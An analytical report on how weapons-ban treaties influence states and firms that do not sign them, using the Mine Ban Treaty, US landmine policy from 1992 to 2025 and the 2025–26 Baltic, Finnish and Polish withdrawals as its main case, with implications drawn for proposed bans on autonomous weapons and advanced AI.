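# Treaties restricting AI or weapons capabilities held by states and firms that do not sign

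## What a treaty can do to states and firms that have not signed it

In a prohibition treaty, states promise to give up a weapon or technology altogether. Three of the best known do not include the states that would have to give up the most. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 bans antipersonnel landmines, the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 bans weapons that scatter many small bomblets, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons of 2017 (the nuclear ban treaty) bans nuclear weapons but has no nuclear-armed member. The United States, Russia, China and India have joined none of the three. Campaigners and some governments now propose similar bans on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated, and on the most advanced artificial intelligence, a capability held by a few states and companies.

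*Norms without the great powers* (Bower, 2015) points out that treaties of this kind are a puzzle for theories of international relations, which generally expect powerful states to make and enforce the rules. The legal version of the puzzle is simpler. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and the holders of a weapon, meaning the states and firms that already have it, can decline. It is therefore unclear why states would negotiate for years over a treaty that obliges Ireland and Costa Rica to forgo nuclear weapons, which neither has ever had.

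Sponsors of a weapons ban often face a choice between a weak text that the states holding the weapon will join and a strong one that they will not. The main forum for rules on conventional weapons is the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members include the main military powers and decide by consensus. *Conventional arms control and the regulation of inhumane weapons*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that a few states that keep, develop or use weapons others regard as inhumane have repeatedly vetoed or stalled stronger rules. Sponsors who choose the strong text believe it will affect the holders anyway, by some route other than legal obligation.

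### The rule of consent

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules for treaties. It defines a party as a state that has consented to be bound and for which the treaty is in force. Every other state is a "third State", or outsider. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outsider without its consent, however many states are parties. For an obligation, Article 35 requires that the parties intend the provision to create it and that the outsider accept it expressly and in writing.

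The commentary *Article 34 General rule regarding third States* bases the rule on the sovereignty and independence of states and treats it as the counterpart to the principle that parties must keep their agreements. It also notes that the rule is not absolute. Article 38 does not prevent a treaty rule from becoming binding on outsiders as customary international law, the rules that states generally follow and regard as law even without a treaty.

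The consent rule in Articles 34 and 35 limits the duties that a treaty's parties can impose on an outsider, but it does not oblige them to go on dealing with the outsider as they did before. An outsider that lays mines breaks no promise under the Mine Ban Treaty, and the parties have no right under that treaty to make it stop or to inspect its depots. They can still make it harder for the outsider to arm itself by refusing to sell it components, host its stockpiles or lend to its arms makers, so far as their other agreements allow.

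Signing a treaty does not usually make a state a party. States often sign first and consent later by ratifying, and lawyers call the first step a "simple signature", as Bradley (2011) explains in *Treaty Signature*. A state that never signed can normally join in one step, by accession. A simple signature carries one duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, which obliges a signatory, until it makes clear that it will not become a party, to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* describes this as an obligation of good faith. It is much weaker than the treaty itself. For example, a state that has signed a disarmament treaty but not ratified it does not yet have to destroy any weapons.

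Some states sign a treaty but do not ratify it. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) reports that 21 of the 95 signatories to the nuclear ban treaty have not ratified it. It also cites the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which regulates weapon sales between countries. The United States signed that treaty but never ratified it, and in April 2019 President Trump announced that the country would withdraw. Legally, this released the United States from little more than the Article 18 duty.

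The same team used a database of 128 arms control agreements to test whether treaty design explains the gap between signature and ratification. The gap had no statistically significant relation to the number of verification mechanisms, the presence of compliance and dispute procedures, or whether an agreement was bilateral or multilateral. The researchers suspect domestic politics, but they base this on individual cases and earlier literature, since a null result on design cannot identify the real cause. A state that signed but did not ratify is still an outsider, although critics can cite its signature against it.

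### How a treaty reaches a firm

A company cannot be a party to a treaty. The Vienna Convention covers treaties between states, and a firm can neither ratify the Mine Ban Treaty nor violate it, so a treaty can affect firms only through national law. When a state ratifies a treaty, the Vienna Convention obliges it to perform the treaty in good faith (Article 26), bars it from using its domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so (Article 27), and normally extends the obligation to its entire territory (Article 29). Its legislature then passes a statute that makes it a crime, for example, to manufacture mines, and a manufacturer obeys or breaks that statute rather than the treaty. Article 9 of the Mine Ban Treaty requires each party to take legal measures, including criminal penalties, against prohibited activity by persons or on territory under its jurisdiction or control.

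How far the statute extends depends on what ties the firm to the state. Territory is the plainest tie, since police can visit a factory or a data centre. Nationality is another, and lets a state regulate companies incorporated under its laws and, to some extent, its citizens abroad. Investment and procurement are looser ties. A state with no authority over a foreign factory that makes mines can still forbid its own pension funds to hold shares in the manufacturer and its own ministries to buy from it.

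If a firm's plant, engineers and registered office are all in a state that has not signed the treaty, the government with power over them has no obligations under it. The parties can put pressure on the firm only through its investors and its foreign market, so their leverage depends on how much the firm needs these. They may have no leverage over a manufacturer that borrows at home and sells only to its own country's army.

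Firms, unlike armies, can also move to a laxer jurisdiction, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe. They see some evidence that European AI rules are already nudging firms out. They cite Meta, which withheld a model from the European Union, and the dozens of firms that asked Brussels in 2025 to delay the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Neither example is quite a relocation, since Meta gave up part of a market for one product, and firms that lobby for a delay presumably want to stay. The team is itself cautious about the argument, because tougher verification did not go with a larger ratification gap in its arms control data. But those data cover states, so they offer little reassurance about firms.

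### What a ban may forbid

A ban may cover a weapon's development (here including its manufacture), possession, transfer or use. Hayashi explains in *Ottawa Convention on Landmines in Two Perspectives* that international humanitarian law, which applies in armed conflict, regulates the use of weapons but not necessarily anything else, while the law of disarmament governs their development, production, possession and transfer.

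The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. It did not lead states to destroy their stocks, according to *Do weapons prohibitions work?*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 did lead to destruction, and major possessors supported both. The Mine Ban Treaty banned the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines in a single agreement.

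Whether pressure works on an outsider depends on how easily others can see the conduct and how much the outsider would lose by giving it up. Using a weapon is normally the easiest conduct to see, because it leaves fragments, craters and injured civilians, sometimes with journalists nearby. In most years it is also the easiest to give up, because an army at peace loses nothing by not laying mines, but it becomes much harder to give up when a war starts.

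Possessing a weapon is worth more to a state than using it, and is harder to detect because stocks sit in guarded depots. A stored weapon is a kind of insurance, and nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that nobody fires. A state can therefore sincerely renounce using a weapon and still refuse to discuss its arsenal.

A transfer needs both a buyer and a seller, so one of them may be in a state that has joined the ban. Parties can therefore do more on their own about transfers than about the other activities the ban covers, if only by refusing to buy. An exporter that stops selling loses revenue and influence but keeps its own capability.

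Development is the hardest activity to monitor, because it happens in laboratories and on computers and may look just like permitted work. States also have to guess how valuable the technology will be. If it seems unpromising, a state gives up almost nothing by promising not to develop it, but a state that fears a rival will develop it first may be unwilling to make that promise.

How easily investigators can establish that a weapon was used depends on the technology. They can usually recognise a mine from its remains, but they may not be able to tell from a drone's wreckage whether a person or a program chose the target, so even the use of autonomous weapons may be hard to establish.

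### The routes to an outsider

Campaigners count on a treaty to influence outsiders in several ways. Stigma makes it politically harder to be seen using, making or holding something that most people regard as unacceptable. Lenders, shareholders and customers put pressure on manufacturers by deserting them, whether or not the manufacturers' own governments support the ban. Allies that have joined may refuse to store or carry the weapon, or to help plan its use in joint operations. If enough states follow the rule and regard it as law, it can become customary law and bind states that have not signed. Trade restrictions deny outsiders goods or markets that members share, and once enough states have joined, an outsider does better by joining than by staying out. All of these effects can reverse when members leave.

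### How to tell whether a ban has had an effect

Whether a treaty restrained a state or firm that did not sign it depends on what that outsider would have done without the treaty, which nobody can observe. Bower's work on the Mine Ban Treaty points to two things that can be observed: whether outsiders changed their conduct and whether they changed how they justify it.

An outsider passes the test of conduct if it stops using, making or exporting the weapon. It passes the test of justification if it accepts that others are entitled to an explanation, for example by arguing that its circumstances are exceptional, or that it shares the treaty's goal and will join one day. A government that regarded the ban as irrelevant could simply say that it never agreed to it. Bower found a good deal of justification by outsiders. *Norms Without the Great Powers*, E-International Relations' review of his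 later book of that name, reports his conclusion that great powers cannot ignore the norm against mines and have to engage with expectations that they officially reject. It also reports his caution that some outsiders try to avoid the treaty through alternative legal structures.

Either test can mislead on its own. An outsider may change its conduct because its budget changed, and a government may borrow the language of a ban to avoid doing anything further. The evidence that a ban had an influence is much stronger when an outsider changes its conduct, cites the ban as a reason and accepts some disadvantage in doing so. The CSIS analysis concedes that a causal link is difficult to prove, and mentions that some people rely on the fact that an outsider's policy changed soon after others adopted the ban. This timing is suggestive, but two rival explanations can produce the same sequence.

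States tend to join bans on weapons they do not need, and this selection can make a treaty look effective when it has changed nothing. Suppose eighty of a hundred states have no use for a certain weapon. Those eighty join a ban and the other twenty stay out. An observer later finds that no party uses the weapon and that several outsiders do. This difference is not evidence that the treaty works, because the eighty would not have used the weapon even without a treaty.

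*State commitments and inhumane conventional weapons* (Karlas, 2023) examines the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the Mine Ban Treaty and the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Of the 197 states that could join, 164 had joined the Mine Ban Treaty when Karlas wrote, 125 the CCW and 110 the cluster munitions convention. Many of the states that had not joined possessed the weapons concerned. He argues that global campaigning cannot explain why some states joined and others did not, since all of them were exposed to the same campaigns. He proposes instead that democracies and states in regions with high ratification rates join readily, while an insecure environment delays or prevents ratification. He tests this with survival analysis, a statistical method used here to model how long states take to ratify.

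Karlas's conference paper *Multilateral arms control* covers eight treaties and 205 states between 1963 and 2018. He argues that states have more to lose by joining if they possess the weapon or face external threats, and he reports that the data confirm this. The pattern may differ for weapons of mass destruction. In *Why and when states adopt commitments on weapons of mass destruction*, Karlas sets out a model in which states that possess or seek such weapons also postpone ratification, but insecurity speeds it up, an effect he calls counter-intuitive. Perhaps an insecure state values a treaty that also binds its rivals, in which case a ban that the weapon's possessors have not joined would offer it little.

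States continue to select themselves into and out of a treaty after it enters into force. Five states have withdrawn from the Mine Ban Treaty, and in 2026 Lebanon decided to join. *Why Nordic governments must uphold the global ban on anti-personnel mines* (International Committee of the Red Cross, 2026) links Lebanon's decision to decades of contamination by mines and cluster munitions. Lebanon suffered from mines before it decided to join, so any restraint it later shows would be poor evidence that membership causes restraint.

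Comparing an outsider with its own past, instead of with the parties, avoids this difficulty but does not rule out the other rival explanation, that armies abandon weapons for military reasons. The campaigners' own case lends support to that explanation. European Leadership Network's *Why states should remain in the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* argues from Afghanistan, Iraq, the Balkans and Ukraine that mines rarely deliver decisive results. The Loop's *Are landmines legitimate self-defence?* makes a similar argument and adds that massive minefields failed to stop offensives in Iraq in 1991 and 2003 and in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020 and 2023. Both argue for staying in the treaty, but if mines are worth so little, a competent army might have dropped them without any treaty, and the ban deserves less credit for their decline. Supporters of withdrawal think that a state which gives up mines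 is exposed when its neighbours have not. If they are right, leaving the treaty is easier to defend, and restraint by an outsider is much harder to explain by military reasons.

Both explanations can be true. Modest political pressure might persuade an army to give up a weapon of marginal value, so the ban may settle a decision that the army had nearly made on military grounds. That would be a real effect, but we could infer little from it about weapons that holders badly want to keep. Better evidence would be a non-signatory state whose generals wanted the weapon and were overruled, or one that paid for a substitute because the original had become an embarrassment. The best evidence would be restraint throughout a war in which the weapon would have helped.

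## How the landmine ban affected armies outside it

The Mine Ban Treaty is the best place to look for evidence of how a weapons ban affects states outside it. The treaty is nearly thirty years old, 35 states have not joined, and since 1999 campaigners have published an annual survey of who lays, makes and sells antipersonnel mines. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) puts Russia's stock at 26.5 million mines, Pakistan's at about 6 million, India's and China's at up to 5 million each, and the United States' at 3 million. Because the campaign wants the ban to succeed, its explanations call for more caution than its counts.

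### How stigma reaches a government that never signed

Stigma works only on a government that expects questions from people whose good opinion it needs. Anti-mine campaigners built that expectation in stages, each dependent on the one before.

Campaigners began with evidence of harm. According to the latest figures from Human Rights Watch (2026), which helped found the campaign in 1992, mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025. At least 84 percent were civilians, and half of the civilians whose age group was known were children. Richard Price's *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), an early study of the campaign, describes how activists then "grafted" their cause onto rules that armies already accepted, above all the rule against weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. This meant they only had to persuade officers that mines broke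 an existing principle.

The next requirement was a clear category. The treaty bans mines that a person sets off by presence, proximity or contact. It does not ban antivehicle mines. It also allows Claymore mines, which spray fragments in one direction, if a soldier fires them by hand, but parties may not rig them with a tripwire. The distinction is somewhat arbitrary, since an antivehicle mine can also kill a farmer on a tractor. But an investigator who finds a mine can usually tell whether the treaty bans it without knowing what the commander intended, which is much easier than proving that a particular artillery strike was disproportionate.

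The treaty then made it clear that most states supported a ban. In December 1997, 122 states signed it, and 162 are now parties. Every year the UN General Assembly votes on a resolution urging all states to join, which records the positions of states outside the treaty. In 1997, 142 states voted in favour and 18 abstained. In 2024, 173 voted in favour, 14 abstained and only Russia voted against.

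The exposure comes from the campaign's monitoring. The campaign has no inspectors and no right to enter a depot, so its researchers use whatever they can find. For the 2025 survey, they read tenders on an Indian procurement website and Telegram posts by Ukrainian workshops, and a South Korean peace group told them about artillery-delivered mines on display at an arms fair. For information on stockpiles, they depend mostly on what governments tell them.

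Finally, officials have to justify keeping landmines. Price calls this a reversal of the burden of proof, because before the campaign critics had to show why an army should give up an ordinary weapon, and afterwards the army had to show why it was an exception. Bower argues that outsiders respond to this pressure because the treaty is "nested" in a wider diplomatic order, so they still deal with its members in alliances, at the United Nations and in arms deals.

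### A test of when an outsider will use mines anyway

A simple inequality describes most of this. The government uses mines when B > S × p, where B is the military advantage of mines over the next-best weapon, S is the political damage to the government if its use of mines becomes known, and p is the chance that it does. The numbers below are invented, and only their relative size matters.

| Situation | B | S | p | S × p | Prediction |
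|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime border | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | No use |
| Limited war | 4 | 10 | 0.8 | 8 | No use |
| War of survival | 40 | 10 | 0.9 | 9 | Use |

Monitoring matters most in the limited war. If p falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the expected loss from using mines drops from 8 to 3, and the army lays them. Monitoring cannot stop the army in the war of survival, because even certain exposure brings a loss of only 10 against an advantage of 40. Campaigners would have to quadruple S, and they will struggle to do so when much of the world sympathises with a country fighting for its existence.

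S is the harm a government suffers from using mines, beyond what it already suffers for its other conduct. A government under heavy sanctions for invading a neighbour or shelling its own towns loses little more by laying mines, so it may use them even when B is small. S is larger for a government that depends on democratic allies.

Years of restraint can also lower B, and so make further restraint easier, because an army that has stopped training with mines and bought other weapons gets less from using them. Price and Bower would add that a strong norm often prevents mine use before anyone weighs the benefits, because staff officers no longer consider mines an option.

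The test is useful only if it predicts which governments will use mines from facts we can check separately. Inferring a low S from the fact that a government used mines would misuse it. The test should predict use by governments in large ground wars and by governments that are already isolated, but by few others.

### Which outsiders still use mines

In the late 1990s the campaign's first surveys reported landmine use by about a dozen governments, some of which had signed the treaty. The number later fell to a handful. Several of those governments stopped when their wars ended and others became parties to the treaty, so stigma explains at most part of the fall.

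The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2024* (2024) named Myanmar, Russia, Iran and North Korea as the only states outside the treaty confirmed to have used mines recently. The 2025 edition named the same four, as does the 2026 edition, according to Human Rights Watch's summary. Myanmar's army is fighting a civil war and has laid mines in every year since the surveys began. Russia has used at least 13 types in Ukraine since its full-scale invasion in 2022. Iran and North Korea laid mines along their borders in 2024 and 2025. The military gain there was probably modest, but both were already among the most heavily sanctioned states in the world.

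The test also predicts restraint in limited wars. Israel, India and Pakistan are all outside the ban and have large armies. All three fought during the period covered by the 2025 survey (mid-2024 to October 2025), but the survey listed none of their governments as a mine user. This is only moderate evidence for stigma, because air strikes and short cross-border exchanges give an army little occasion to lay new minefields.

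The 2026 survey also includes an unconfirmed report that US forces "may have used antivehicle mines" in or near populated areas of Iran in March 2026 (quoted in Common Dreams, 2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the claim to the investigative group Bellingcat and reports that the White House has refused to comment. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) is less specific, listing the United States as "possibly" among the states outside the treaty with new mine use.

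The weapon in question is GATOR, a system that scatters mines from aircraft. Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) says that published images show BLU-91/B antivehicle mines close to villages. Human Rights Watch also notes that GATOR can deliver antipersonnel mines and asks the Pentagon which munitions were involved. That is a fair question, but GATOR's ability to carry antipersonnel mines does not show that it dropped any. The treaty allows even its parties to use antivehicle mines, so the reported use, if confirmed, would not involve the banned weapon. Human Rights Watch does not list the United States among the states outside the treaty that used antipersonnel mines.

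### Production, exports and stockpiles

More than 50 states once made antipersonnel mines, and as many as 40 have stopped. By the 2025 count, four states outside the ban had stopped: Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States. Twelve others outside the ban were still listed as producers, but the list includes any state that has not promised to give up making mines for good. The researchers thought that only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea were actively producing or developing them. Singapore remains listed, although its only known manufacturer announced in 2015 that it had left the business.

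*Landmine Monitor 2026* raises to 15 its count of states outside the treaty that make mines or keep the option to do so. Five appear to be making them now, the previous four and Poland. Poland was a party until February 2026, so at least part of the increase comes from a state leaving the treaty rather than from a policy change by a long-standing outsider. Long-standing outsiders are also acquiring or developing new mines. India began receiving the first of 700,000 new "Nipun" mines at the end of 2021, and a South Korean company is developing an artillery-delivered mine, with mass production planned for 2030–2031.

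Exports changed the most. Nine countries outside the treaty have at some point adopted formal moratoria on exporting antipersonnel mines, including China, India, Russia, Israel, Pakistan and the United States. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines conclusively documented no transfers between states from 1999 until the United States supplied mines to Ukraine in late 2024, though it had found signs of other transfers. Deminers in Afghanistan cleared Iranian mines stamped 1999 and 2000, although Iran says it stopped exporting in 1997. Iran's defence ministry was advertising two types of mine for export in August 2025.

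The campaign credits this near-halt to its own movement and to the stigma the treaty created. The dates fit the movement's influence better than the treaty's, since the American moratorium began in October 1992 and the wider halt in the mid-1990s, before the treaty existed. The halt also lasted for a commercial reason. Once more than 160 states had promised not to acquire mines, exporters had few lawful customers left, whatever their governments thought of the norm.

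The reported fall in stockpiles outside the ban is weaker evidence of its effect than it appears. The campaign estimated in 1999 that states outside the ban held about 160 million antipersonnel mines, and it now thinks they may hold fewer than 50 million. But it once put China's stock alone at 110 million, and in 2014 China told the researchers that it had "less than" five million. The researchers do not know how China counted. If the 160 million included the old estimate for China, revising that one figure could account for nearly the whole decline. Several of these states, including China, Russia and the United States, have destroyed some mines, though often because the mines were obsolete.

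### How China, India and Russia explain themselves

India gives the most conventional justification. In the 2024 debate at the United Nations, it repeated that it supports the treaty's humanitarian aims but cannot join because of its particular security needs. Pakistan, Cuba, Egypt, Iran and South Korea said much the same. India has abstained on the annual resolution every year since 1997. Its statements therefore meet the justification test from the previous section, but its factories have kept making mines, and its conduct has changed mainly on exports.

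China has said less but conceded somewhat more. It adopted an export moratorium, and it neither opposed nor abstained in the 2024 vote. The researchers have no evidence that it is producing mines now, though it has not promised to refrain. When a private campaign asked about its stockpile, China gave a figure, which nobody can check. The treaty did not oblige it to answer, so its reply suggests that the government thinks the norm has some bearing on China.

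For years Russia seemed to feel some pressure from the ban, though it had not joined. In 2004 its defence minister told parliament that the country had spent or planned to spend 3.33 billion roubles, then about $116 million, on new munitions, including alternatives to antipersonnel mines. In 2015 the designers of its POM-3 mine claimed that a seismic sensor could distinguish soldiers from civilians. Whether or not this was true, they were responding to the campaign's main complaint. After 2022, Russian forces used the POM-3 in Ukraine. In 2023 Russia, which had always abstained on the UN resolution on the ban, became the first state to vote against it. Its justifications weakened after its conduct changed, which suggests that they had been easy to offer while it had little use for new minefields.

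### American policy from 1992 to 2025

The United States is the most informative country outside the ban because its officials have argued about mines in public for more than thirty years. It last used antipersonnel mines on a large scale in 1991, when its forces deployed 117,634 of them in Iraq and Kuwait, according to *Understanding Landmines*, a guide by FCNL, a Quaker lobby group in Washington. It suspended exports of these mines a year later.

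The Clinton administration stayed out of the treaty in 1997 after failing to win an exception for the Korean Peninsula, where mines were part of the defence against a North Korean invasion. It later aimed to join by 2006 if the military could find alternatives. George W. Bush dropped that aim in 2004 but promised that after 2010 the United States would stop using persistent mines, which stay dangerous until they are cleared or detonated. In 2014 the Obama administration limited its use of antipersonnel mines to Korea and said it would work towards joining the treaty.

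In 2020, Donald Trump's first administration again allowed US commanders to plan to use mines outside Korea, provided the mines destroyed or deactivated themselves. Vic Mercado, the senior Pentagon official who announced the change, called mines "a vital tool" that the military could not responsibly forgo. He cited a Pentagon study that found the earlier limits had left a "critical capability gap".

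Joe Biden restored the limits in June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Outside Korea, the United States would no longer use antipersonnel mines or help anyone else do what the treaty forbids. It would also not produce, acquire or export them. The Pentagon issued detailed rules for this policy in March 2023. Common Dreams' *'Devastating': Amnesty Rips Hegseth Memo Reversing Limits on Landmines* (2025) recounts that the White House cited the harm to civilians and contrasted its own policy with Russia's "irresponsible" use. In November and December 2024, the Biden administration sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, against both its own policy and the 1992 moratorium. At least 29 countries and the European Union expressed concern.

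The Department of War (2025), as the Pentagon now calls itself, cancelled the March 2023 landmine rules on 2 December 2025. In a memo, Secretary Pete Hegseth noted that the president had rescinded Biden's policy. He described mines as a "force multiplier" that slows and channels an attacker while needing fewer troops and less ammunition. His interim policy has no geographic limits and lets regional commanders authorise mines in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances. It also allows new production and lets the military destroy existing mines only if they are inoperable or unsafe. Hegseth ordered officials to recommend a permanent policy within 90 days and left the interim rules in force until he signs one.

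Even under this memo, American forces may not use persistent mines. Every mine they activate must be designed to destroy itself within 30 days and to have a backup that deactivates it. In some respects this is stricter than the rules on mines in the amended protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which the United States has accepted. Hegseth cites that protocol repeatedly but never mentions the Mine Ban Treaty, which Biden's officials had used as their standard. Bower warned that states outside the treaty might escape the norm through alternative legal structures, and this looks like an example. The United States still justifies its policy, but under rules that it helped to write and that permit the weapon.

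Because the United States never joined, all of these changes were executive policy decisions. A state that has joined the treaty and wants mines back has to notify the United Nations and wait six months, but an American president can change course with a memorandum, and since 2014 each change of party in the White House has brought one. Some administrations therefore seem to see a real political penalty for using mines and others a negligible one, so a single value of S for "the United States" does not capture the difference.

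### Whether mines had simply lost their military value

Several commanders have supported the rival explanation that armies gave up mines because they no longer needed them. In January 2024 the head of Latvia's armed forces argued that other weapons were far more efficient, that mines did little against mechanised infantry, and that guarding minefields around the clock took too many people. In December 2024 Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee that his forces could defend the country without leaving the treaty. Finland's military said in 2022 that antipersonnel mines were not a critical capability.

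These officers, however, all served states that were bound by the treaty at the time. They had spent years planning without mines and had good reason to make the substitutes work. Margarita Petrova argues in *Banning Obsolete Weapons or Reshaping Perceptions of Military Utility* (2010) that campaigns against weapons change what soldiers and officials regard as useful. If she is right, a general's low opinion of mines may partly result from the ban, so we cannot treat that opinion as an independent cause of the army's restraint.

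Russia developed the POM-3 and India ordered the Nipun, which suggests that mines were not obsolete. The Pentagon's complaint in 2020 is stronger evidence, because its planners said that a political restriction had deprived them of something they needed. Their position was close to that of the generals described earlier, who wanted a weapon and were overruled. But the administration that made the claim was also looking for grounds to lift the restriction, which weakens the evidence.

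Recent large wars show that armies still find antipersonnel mines useful. Russia mined long stretches of the front in Ukraine. Ukraine has used antipersonnel mines too, although it is still a party to the ban. Some were 3D-printed and dropped from drones, and President Zelenskyy called those supplied by the United States "essential mines to stop Russian assaults". Poland plans to buy almost 15 million mines. Recorded casualties from factory-made antipersonnel mines tripled between 2020 and 2024 to 1,540, the most since 2011.

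A narrower version of the explanation still holds. Mines are of little help to an army that patrols among civilians, moves quickly or fights mainly from the air, which is how the United States and its allies fought most of their wars between 1991 and 2021. They are far more useful to an army that must hold a long front against repeated infantry attacks with too few soldiers. In terms of the test, B had been low for many armies because of the wars they were fighting, and when it rose, the stigma did not rise with it. We therefore cannot infer from the good record of the 2000s and 2010s how outsiders would have behaved under serious military pressure, and the record since 2022 suggests that many would have used mines.

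Stigma still influenced one American decision during the war in Ukraine. When the State Department confirmed the first transfer of antipersonnel mines in November 2024, its spokesperson said that the United States had already been supplying antitank mines "for some time". Ukraine was short of soldiers and facing infantry assaults throughout, so military need alone does not easily explain why antipersonnel mines arrived so much later. The delay matches the terms of the treaty, which bans antipersonnel mines but not antitank mines. Part of the reason may be that Ukraine was a party and would break its own obligations by accepting antipersonnel mines, so the treaty may have restrained the United States partly by binding Ukraine. The restraint lasted for more than two and a half years of the war, until the Biden administration decided that Ukraine's need was greater.

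## Why members leave when an outsider uses the banned weapon

A country that gives up a weapon gets a hostile neighbour's restraint in return only if the neighbour gives it up too. Joining a mine ban alone may still be worthwhile, because it keeps the country's own farmland free of mines and brings it closer to other members. Sydorenko and Ivasiv (2025), in *Security vs. Norms*, recall that many governments in Central and Eastern Europe once saw the Mine Ban Treaty as a gateway to NATO and the European Union. Once a country has joined both, it no longer has that reason to stay in the treaty.

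### How an attack changes a member's calculation

A member stays in the treaty while q × B < L, an inequality like the one for outsiders. B is again the military advantage of mines, q is the chance of a war in which the member would need them, and L is the political damage from leaving.

To use invented numbers, suppose q is 0.02 and B is 10 in a quiet decade. The option of using mines is then worth 0.2, far less than an L of 4, so the member stays. Now suppose the neighbour invades another country and the war settles into a long infantry front. If q rises to 0.15 and B to 40, the option is worth 6. L may also fall, say to 3, because allies sympathise and several threatened states can leave together and share the criticism. The member then leaves, even though its view of the harm mines do to civilians may not have changed.

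An outsider can prompt members to leave a treaty without using the banned weapon. Five states have left the Mine Ban Treaty, and only Lithuania mentioned Russia's mines in its formal notice. Estonia and Latvia cited the invasion of Ukraine, Poland cited the aggression of Russia and Belarus, and Finland named no country. Russia's mines would have been a weak military reason to leave, because an army cannot protect itself from enemy mines by laying its own. The five governments wanted a way to slow an invasion.

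### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Lithuania first left another treaty, the Convention on Cluster Munitions, giving notice on 6 September 2024 and withdrawing on 6 March 2025. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), no state had previously withdrawn from a global humanitarian treaty. In its notice, which the UN published as *Lithuania* (2024), the government said it had signed early in the hope that every other state in the region would follow. Some did not, including Russia, which invaded Ukraine and used cluster munitions widely there. Lithuania had never owned cluster munitions but now wanted the option, and it argued that newer models leave fewer unexploded bomblets.

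In March 2025, ministers from the Baltic states and Poland recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty as well, and Finland's prime minister followed in April (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). The UN, which keeps the treaty's official records, published the five withdrawal notices as *Estonia*, *Latvia*, *Lithuania*, *Finland* and *Poland* (all 2025).

| State | Joined | Notice | Exit took effect | Argument in the notice |
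|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Needs the widest freedom of action |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Alternatives cannot replace mines |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Membership did not keep Russian mines out of Ukraine |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Must be ready for a long, large-scale war |
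| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Enemies could exploit its restraint |

Poland's exit from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention took effect on 20 February 2026, the required six months after its notice of 20 August 2025, and press reports from Warsaw confirm that date. The convention's own country page, *Poland*, wrongly gives 1 February 2026. Some later summaries put Finland's or Poland's exit in 2025, the year both countries gave notice.

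Lithuania's argument about Ukraine is true, but it does not support leaving, since an outsider can use mines against a former member just as easily. Poland's argument is better. Latvia's is odd because its own commander had a low opinion of mines in 2024. Estonia was more careful and described the value of mines as an "assumption". Neither Latvia's notice nor Estonia's explains what changed the military assessment.

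The governments' plans differ. The National reports that domestic manufacturers are to start supplying Poland's almost 15 million mines in 2026, and that Polish officials have raised the possibility of exporting some to allies. That stockpile would be larger than any that campaigners attribute to a state other than Russia. Finland plans to begin producing one million mines in 2028. Human Rights Watch says Latvia and Lithuania intend to develop or acquire mines, but does not list Estonia, which may have wanted only the option to do so.

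A member that has destroyed its stocks cannot rearm on the day it leaves. Finland will have been outside the treaty for about two years before it starts producing mines. Reuters' *Poland can mine border within 48 hours after Ottawa Convention exit* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Donald Tusk said in February 2026 that Poland would be able to mine its eastern border within 48 hours. Since Poland reported that it had finished destroying its old mines in April 2016, he was presumably referring to mines still on order. A treaty that banned only the use of mines would not have caused this delay.

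The five states that left the mine ban still accept some rules on mines. Lithuania promised to fence, mark and record its minefields, and it remains bound by the weaker mine protocol of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In the committee vote on the 2025 UN resolution supporting the ban, all five abstained, which has been India's position since 1997.

### An exit clause that rewards leaving early

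Article 20 of the Mine Ban Treaty lets any party withdraw if it fully explains its reasons. The withdrawal takes effect six months after the UN receives the notice. If the state is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains bound until the conflict is over. The Convention on Cluster Munitions has the same rules.

The drafters wanted to stop governments from dropping the ban when it protects civilians most. But the rule also means that a state that thinks it might need mines has to leave while it is still at peace, before it knows whether war will come. Had Russia attacked Poland in January 2026, Poland's withdrawal would not have taken effect, and the ban would have bound it throughout the war. If the treaty had allowed exit in wartime, some of the five might have stayed.

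### Ukraine's attempt to suspend the treaty

Ukraine had waited too long to withdraw under Article 20. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy signed a decree on withdrawal on 29 June 2025, but withdrawal would not have taken effect until the war ended. On 18 July Ukraine told the UN in a single sentence (*Ukraine*, 2025) that it had decided to "suspend the operation" of the treaty as of the day before, although the treaty does not mention suspension.

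Human Rights Watch (2025) describes and disputes the legal case in Ukraine's draft law. Ukraine relies on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which in some cases lets a state withdraw from a treaty or suspend it after a fundamental change of circumstances. Ukraine argues that when it joined the mine ban, it was counting on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom promised not to use force against it. It also argues that it could not have foreseen Russia's invasion.

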